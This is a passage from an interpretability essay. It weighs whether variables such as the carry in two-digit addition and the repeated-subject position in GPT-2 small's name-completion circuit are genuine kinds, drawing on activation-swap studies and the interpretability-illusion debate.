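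The tasks include two-digit addition, with a variable for the carry from the units to the tens. If the base is 17+25 and the source is 30+47, the swap should remove the carry and change the answer from 42 to 32. (The paper defines a carry as a total "greater than 10", which would exclude 5+5, presumably by mistake.) Mueller and colleagues compared five kinds of map. The table gives interchange accuracy as a percentage, first averaged over layers and then for the best layer.

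| What the method swaps | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 29 / 35 | 35 / 45 |
| Selected neurons | 33 / 43 | 47 / 58 |
| Selected principal components (directions in which activations vary most) | 32 / 44 | 37 / 56 |
| Selected features from a sparse autoencoder (a network trained to describe activations with few active features) | 32 / 44 | 38 / 55 |
| Coordinates from distributed alignment search | 31 / 35 | 54 / 65 |

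They conclude that the Gemma results are at chance and that Llama shows only faint signs of a carry. The methods can work on other tasks. On multiple-choice questions, distributed alignment search reached 91% in Llama for a variable that records the position of the right answer.

The 65% score can be compared with two baselines. Half of the swaps use random sources, which change the carry about half the time, and the other half always change it. A location that later layers ignore would therefore score about 25%. The second baseline is a map that copies the source's whole answer. In one of the swaps that always change the carry, the base is 17+75 and the source is 11+71. Removing the carry from 17+75 should turn 92 into 82, which is also the answer to 11+71. If the other swaps of this type are similar, copying would get all of them right and almost all the random ones wrong, for a total of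 about 50%. Llama's best score for swapping the whole activation, 45%, is close to that. Distributed alignment search beats copying by only 15 points.

Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no carry variable, or may store it non-linearly. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a later competition based on the benchmark, reports that non-linear methods did substantially better at locating variables. That may be real progress, but we need to compare any high score for the carry with one from an untrained network. The linear evidence is no more encouraging, since the same Llama model hardly needed the carry that Sutter and colleagues seemed to find in it. For now I would drop the carry as an explanation of how Llama-3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers.

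Even a perfect score here would leave half of the question open, because nothing carries into the units column, so every carry in this part of the benchmark is generated rather than propagated. The benchmark also discards any swap whose base or source the model gets wrong, which would hide an exception like 5+5.

### Formats that make carrying easier

Whether a network has a carry may depend on how its training data formats the sums. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer that multiplies four-digit numbers and writes a space before each digit of the answer. The network uses each space to store the carry for the next digit. Carries in multiplication can be much larger than 1, and the activations for different values lie around a ring. The paper contrasts this network with large language models, whose training data never required them to learn a systematic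 carry. The ring is good evidence that this network represents the carry, so the variable is worth keeping provisionally. Swapping activations between sums that reach the same carry in different ways would better test whether it is one kind.

Writing the answer from right to left also makes long runs easier. *The Confidence Shortcut* points out that if a column's digits total 9, a 0 in the answer means the column received a carry and passed it on, while a 9 means it received no carry. The network can therefore read the next carry from the column it has just finished, however far away the carry began.

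Written working puts the carry in the text. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses four-digit sums in which each line gives a column's digits, the incoming carry, the total, the digit to write and the outgoing carry. Generated and propagated carries both appear as "carry 1", so the next column receives the same words in either case. The experiment changes the incoming carry while keeping the rest of the arithmetic fixed, then uses distributed alignment search to look for the carry inside the model. The model's activations may still differ between the two cases, because it can still attend to the earlier digits and might compute the carry from them. A researcher could check this by writing a carry that contradicts those digits and seeing whether the model follows the written carry or the digits.

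## Worked case: the repeated name in a sentence

Researchers found the most important division among the realizers of the subject in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" by experimenting on a network. They couldn't use grammar to predict how to divide these realizers, as they could use arithmetic to suggest a division for the carry before running any tests.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like this one. They measured its preference between the two names by the difference in their logits. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next word before it converts the scores into probabilities, and a difference of d makes one word e^d times as probable as the other. Across 100,000 sentences, the average difference was 3.56 in favour of the right name, a ratio of about 35 to 1, and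 the model preferred the right name to the subject in 99.3% of them. Accuracy is lower if other words count too, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses this task as a reference case, reports 79.7%.

### How GPT-2 small finds the other name

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. A head "attends to" an earlier word when it takes information from that word's position. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that do most of the work, roughly as follows:

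1. At the second "John", several heads attend to the first "John" or to the word after it. Their output records that the name is a repeat and where it first appeared.
2. At the final "to", four heads attend to the second "John" and pass on a signal that steers later heads away from that name. Wang and colleagues call these S-inhibition heads, with S for "subject".
3. Three later heads, the name movers, attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

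"Interpretability in the Wild" tested this account by replacing the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences containing three different names. The circuit alone kept 87% of the logit difference. But a deliberate search found groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, so the account is incomplete.

If the network has a "subject" variable, the natural place to look for it is the signal from the S-inhibition heads, because that signal determines which name the name movers copy.

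### Separating the name from its position

That signal could identify the subject by name ("avoid John") or by position ("avoid the second name"). In ordinary sentences the two always agree. Wang and colleagues separated them by pasting in the S-inhibition heads' output from other sentences. The table shows their six conditions applied to the running example, which is always the base. A positive number means the model scores "Mary" higher than "John".

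| Source | Name signal | Position signal | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John …, John gave | John | second | 3.55 |
| Alice and Bob …, Bob gave | unrelated | second | 2.45 |
| John and Mary …, Mary gave | Mary | second | 1.77 |
| John and Mary …, John gave | John | first | −0.99 |
| Bob and Alice …, Bob gave | unrelated | first | −1.96 |
| Mary and John …, Mary gave | Mary | first | −3.16 |

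The two signals roughly add up. Let P be 1 if the position signal is the original one and −1 if it is reversed. Let N be 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the other name in the sentence. Then

logit difference ≈ 2.31P + 0.99N,

with an average error of less than 0.3. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as the name.

The simple model's predictions are wrong in the third and fourth rows. In the third, the source's subject is Mary, so the model predicts that the answer will change to "John", but the network still prefers "Mary". In the fourth, the subject is still John, so the model predicts that the answer will stay "Mary", but on average the network switches to "John". A model with only the position would predict the preferred name in all six rows.

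The two signals also have different origins. When Wang and colleagues changed the position information in the output of the heads from the first step, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they changed it in the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but not the position had less than 8% of that effect. So these heads supply the position signal but hardly any of the name signal.

What "position" means is less clear. Adding words to the start of the sentence made almost no difference (3.56 before and 3.57 after), so the signal doesn't depend on absolute position. "Position" could still mean "the second name" or "the name this many words back", because the extra words changed neither. Sentences with different numbers of words between the two Johns could distinguish these two readings.

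It is similarly unclear whether the variable represents the subject of "gave" or the repeated name. Wang and colleagues tried passages in which both names occur twice. In one of them, John and Mary go to a store, an extra sentence mentions that Mary enjoyed her day, and then John hands over some milk. The model preferred the wrong name in 23% of these passages, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John. A model that tracked only the subject shouldn't have made so many more errors, and one that only looked for a repeated name would have had no basis for choosing, since both names were repeated. The variable is therefore best restricted to sentences in which only the subject's name occurs twice.

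### Heads that take over after damage

Wang and colleagues also switched off all three name movers, expecting the model to fail. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They called the eight heads with the largest effects backup name movers. They suspect, but did not test, that the cause is dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

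Backup heads make knockouts hard to interpret. Someone who saw only the 5% drop might conclude that the name movers hardly matter. Wang and colleagues compare this to a network with two identical circuits, either of which can produce the answer. A researcher who finds only one can reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly and still miss half the mechanism.

The backup heads' activations can't belong in the realizer set for "subject = John", because these heads act at the stage where the network copies out the answer. At most they realize "answer = Mary".

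Even for that variable, whether the backup heads' response to the knockout counts depends on what the researcher is claiming. If the claim is about how the intact network answers, their response is outside the map's domain, because no input sentence switches off the three heads. It is a possible realizer but not an actual one, like the pain of a hypothetical Martian. The backup heads' ordinary activations do belong in the domain, and some of these heads already helped slightly before the knockout.

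A claim about what would happen after someone edits the network has to include the edited network in its domain. The backup heads then need their own tests, because they are a mixed group and we can't infer much about them from evidence about the name movers. Before the knockout, four of the eight behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, and one favoured "John".

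### A swap that opens an unused path

A knockout can activate normally quiet heads. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that swapping part of an activation can similarly open a path that the network doesn't normally use.

To show how, suppose that an activation consists of two numbers, (p, q). The first, p, is 1 if the second name is the repeated one and −1 if the first name is, but later layers don't use it. The second, q, is always 0, but changing it would affect later layers. Swapping p, q or both between two sentences therefore has no effect on the answer. Now suppose that a researcher uses a map with the coordinates p + q and p − q, and swaps only the sum.

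| Activation | p | q | p + q | p − q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: second name repeated | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source: first name repeated | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Base with the source's sum | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The swap changes q to −1, a value that no sentence produces. If this makes later layers favour "John", the sum will look like the position variable. But the sum varies with position only because of p, which no later layer uses. Its effect on the answer comes entirely from q, which is normally constant.

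Makelov and colleagues found something close to this in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search to find two directions for the position, one among the neurons of layer 8 (counting from 0) and one in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Wang and colleagues had found that the layer 8 neurons made little difference to this task.

To test whether a direction was genuine, they removed the part of it that can't affect later layers, then repeated the swap. The layer has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of neuron space have no effect. Every part of the residual stream can affect at least one later head, so there they removed the part that the three name movers can't read. They also swapped the whole activation. The first figure in each cell is the share of the original logit difference that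 the swap removed, and a figure above 100% means the preference reversed on average. The second is interchange accuracy.

| What they swapped | Neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% / 4.2% | 140.7% / 74.8% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% / 0.2% | 127.5% / 63.1% |
| The whole activation | −8% / 0.0% | 123.6% / 54.8% |

The residual-stream direction passes easily. The neuron direction loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and swapping all the neurons slightly strengthens the preference for the right name. Makelov and colleagues call the result for the neuron direction an interpretability illusion.

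### What counts as a genuine realizer

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject that label. They apply the test to a toy network that Makelov and colleagues designed. The network maps an input x to three units with values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. Everyone agrees that the third unit carries the signal. If the base is 1 and the source is 5, swapping that unit changes the output from 1 to 5. But keeping only the connected part of its direction raises the output to just 1.8, so a genuine realizer seems to fail the test.

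This counterexample depends on how the directions are scaled. Makelov and colleagues define their swaps along directions of length 1, and removing the disconnected part leaves a shorter one. Restoring its length changes the output to 5 and the third unit passes, although Wu and colleagues say this would make the result worse. The suspicious direction, an equal mix of the first two units, also passes. The output depends on a single weighted sum, so every direction that affects it has the same connected part once that part is rescaled to length 1. The test is therefore useless in the toy network, though it can be informative in a layer with 768 outputs.

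Wu and colleagues' better objection is that networks often spread information across many units, and we shouldn't expect the activations that inputs produce to line up neatly with what later layers read. Makelov and colleagues concede part of this. In the two-number example, you could also describe the same numbers by saying that p + q and p − q both carry the position and that their effects normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues prefer the description with an unused path because exact cancellation seems unlikely to be common, and because they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

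Wu and colleagues instead test the direction by its interchange accuracy on examples not used to fit it. They got about 70% in the residual stream and 4% among the neurons, and they interpret the 4% as a failure to find anything. So the two groups agree about which direction to use in GPT-2 but disagree about why.

They would disagree about a direction that worked through an unused path and changed most of the answers. High accuracy on new examples wouldn't settle that case. Makelov and colleagues tested their suspicious direction on new names, places and sentence templates, and it still removed 46.7% of the preference. They point out that three components with effects of that size would be enough to change the answer.

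Swapping the whole activation is the more relevant check for judging realizers. In the two-number example, (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have the same effect on later layers, so they can't be realizers of two values that should differ in their effects. The activation (0, −1) does change the answer, but it isn't a realizer of anything because no input produces it. Swapping whole activations can miss a variable whose effects cancel out, so researchers should also measure accuracy on new examples.

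Wu and colleagues also found that the position is spread across heads. In layer 8, swaps in a single head had 0% accuracy, and swaps in the two most important heads together stayed below 20%. Only swapping the heads' combined output worked well. The position is therefore a single distributed realizer rather than several alternative ones.

### Longer lists

With only two names, position is an easy way to tell them apart. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studies what happens when a model must track up to 20 groups of linked items. The study tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

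In a short version of their task, the base is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" The source is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They paste the source's activation at the last position into the base, just before the model retrieves the answer. The new answer shows what the activation contained:

| Mechanism | What the activation specifies | Answer in the base |
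|---|---|---|
| Position | the second pair | jam |
| Word | the pair containing "Ann" | ale |
| Pointer | the item "pie" | pie |
| No effect | – | tea |

A pointer to the answer is hard to distinguish from the answer itself, so the researchers ran another test in which the source's answer was "cod", a word that didn't appear in the base. Pasting the source's activation into the base didn't make the model answer "cod", but pasting the activation from the next layer did. This suggests that the earlier activation held a pointer, which had nothing to refer to in the base.

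Position dominates for the first and last groups in a list. For groups in the middle of a list of 20, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and many of the others were wrong answers from groups close to the right position. For these middle groups, the models also use the word and the pointer. The word matters more when the answer comes last in its group, and the pointer matters more when it comes first. This makes sense because an activation in these models can only carry information from its own word and the words before it. In "Tim loves tea", the activation at "Tim" can't contain anything about "tea", so the word "tea" alone can't lead the model back to "Tim".

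Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the three mechanisms, following the approach that Pîslar and colleagues used for addition. If the position, word and pointer select groups i_P, i_L and i_R, the score for group i is

Y_i = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] · 1{i = i_R}.

The first term is a bell curve around the selected position, wider for groups in the middle. Each of the other terms adds a bonus to exactly one group. For Gemma-2 2B on one task, the combined model's predicted probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the network's, where 1 means identical. (This is not the share of answers that were right.) A model that put all the probability on the selected position scored 0.44, worse than the 0.5 scored by giving every group the same probability.

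That comparison makes position look worse than it is, because the measure heavily penalizes a model for being certain and slightly wrong. A bell curve for position alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84. The other two mechanisms still clearly add something, since removing the word lowered the score from 0.94 to 0.75 when the answer came last in its group.

Earlier researchers had explained this behaviour by position alone. The strongest evidence for that explanation came from lists of two or three groups, and every group in a list of two is either first or last. These studies resemble the imagined records of green jade that turned out to contain only jadeite.

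*Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) confirms that the three mechanisms occur in 22 models, but finds that the mix depends on a model's architecture. Position was the most common mechanism in the 13 models that use RoPE, a standard method of encoding word positions, the same way in every layer. In each of the nine models that vary the method between layers, the most common was either the word or the pointer. Position's share of the answers that the three mechanisms explained ranged from 65% in Qwen2.5 72B to 22% in Gemma-4 2B.

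The models in that comparison also differ in other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra looked at small models that differed only in architecture. In models where only every other layer can attend to all the earlier text, removing the position encoding from those layers cut the ratio of position to the other two mechanisms from 0.40 to 0.14 at one stage of training and from 0.27 to 0.13 at another. But the word was already the most common mechanism in all of these small models, so weakening position did not change which mechanism came first.

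*Slot Machines* (2026) reports another division, between the representations of the current person or thing and the previous one. In the models tested, the two lie in nearly perpendicular directions, and the representation of the previous one has more limited uses later in the network.

### Verdicts on the name, the position and the subject

We should keep the position variable in GPT-2 small as a real category when explaining how the model chooses between two names and only the subject's is repeated. The variable passes both sides' tests and works with new names, places and templates. The 75% accuracy from swapping only the position isn't a strong reason for doubt, because the name signal still works against the change. This conclusion doesn't extend to long lists in other models, where position is unreliable for items in the middle.

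The name should provisionally count as a separate variable. It clearly affects the answer, since replacing "John" with an unrelated name lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. But the swaps that located a direction in GPT-2 all targeted the position. Nobody in this dispute tested whether results for some names predict results for others, so it is too early to call the name a kind.

The combined variable, "subject = John", should be split. It is closer to total cholesterol than to jade, because an ordinary sentence contains both signals at once, while each sample of jade is one mineral or the other. "Change the subject to Mary" could mean changing the name signal, the position signal or both, and the resulting logit differences are 1.77, −0.99 and −3.16. The position signal also doesn't correspond to a fixed name. "Second name" refers to John in one sentence and Mary in another, so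 a map can't assign it to either without using the rest of the sentence.

A weighted total of the two signals, 2.31P + 0.99N, fits all six averages fairly well, so it might work better than either signal alone. But Wang and colleagues chose the weights to match those same averages. The total needs to predict the answers to new sentences before it can replace the separate variables.
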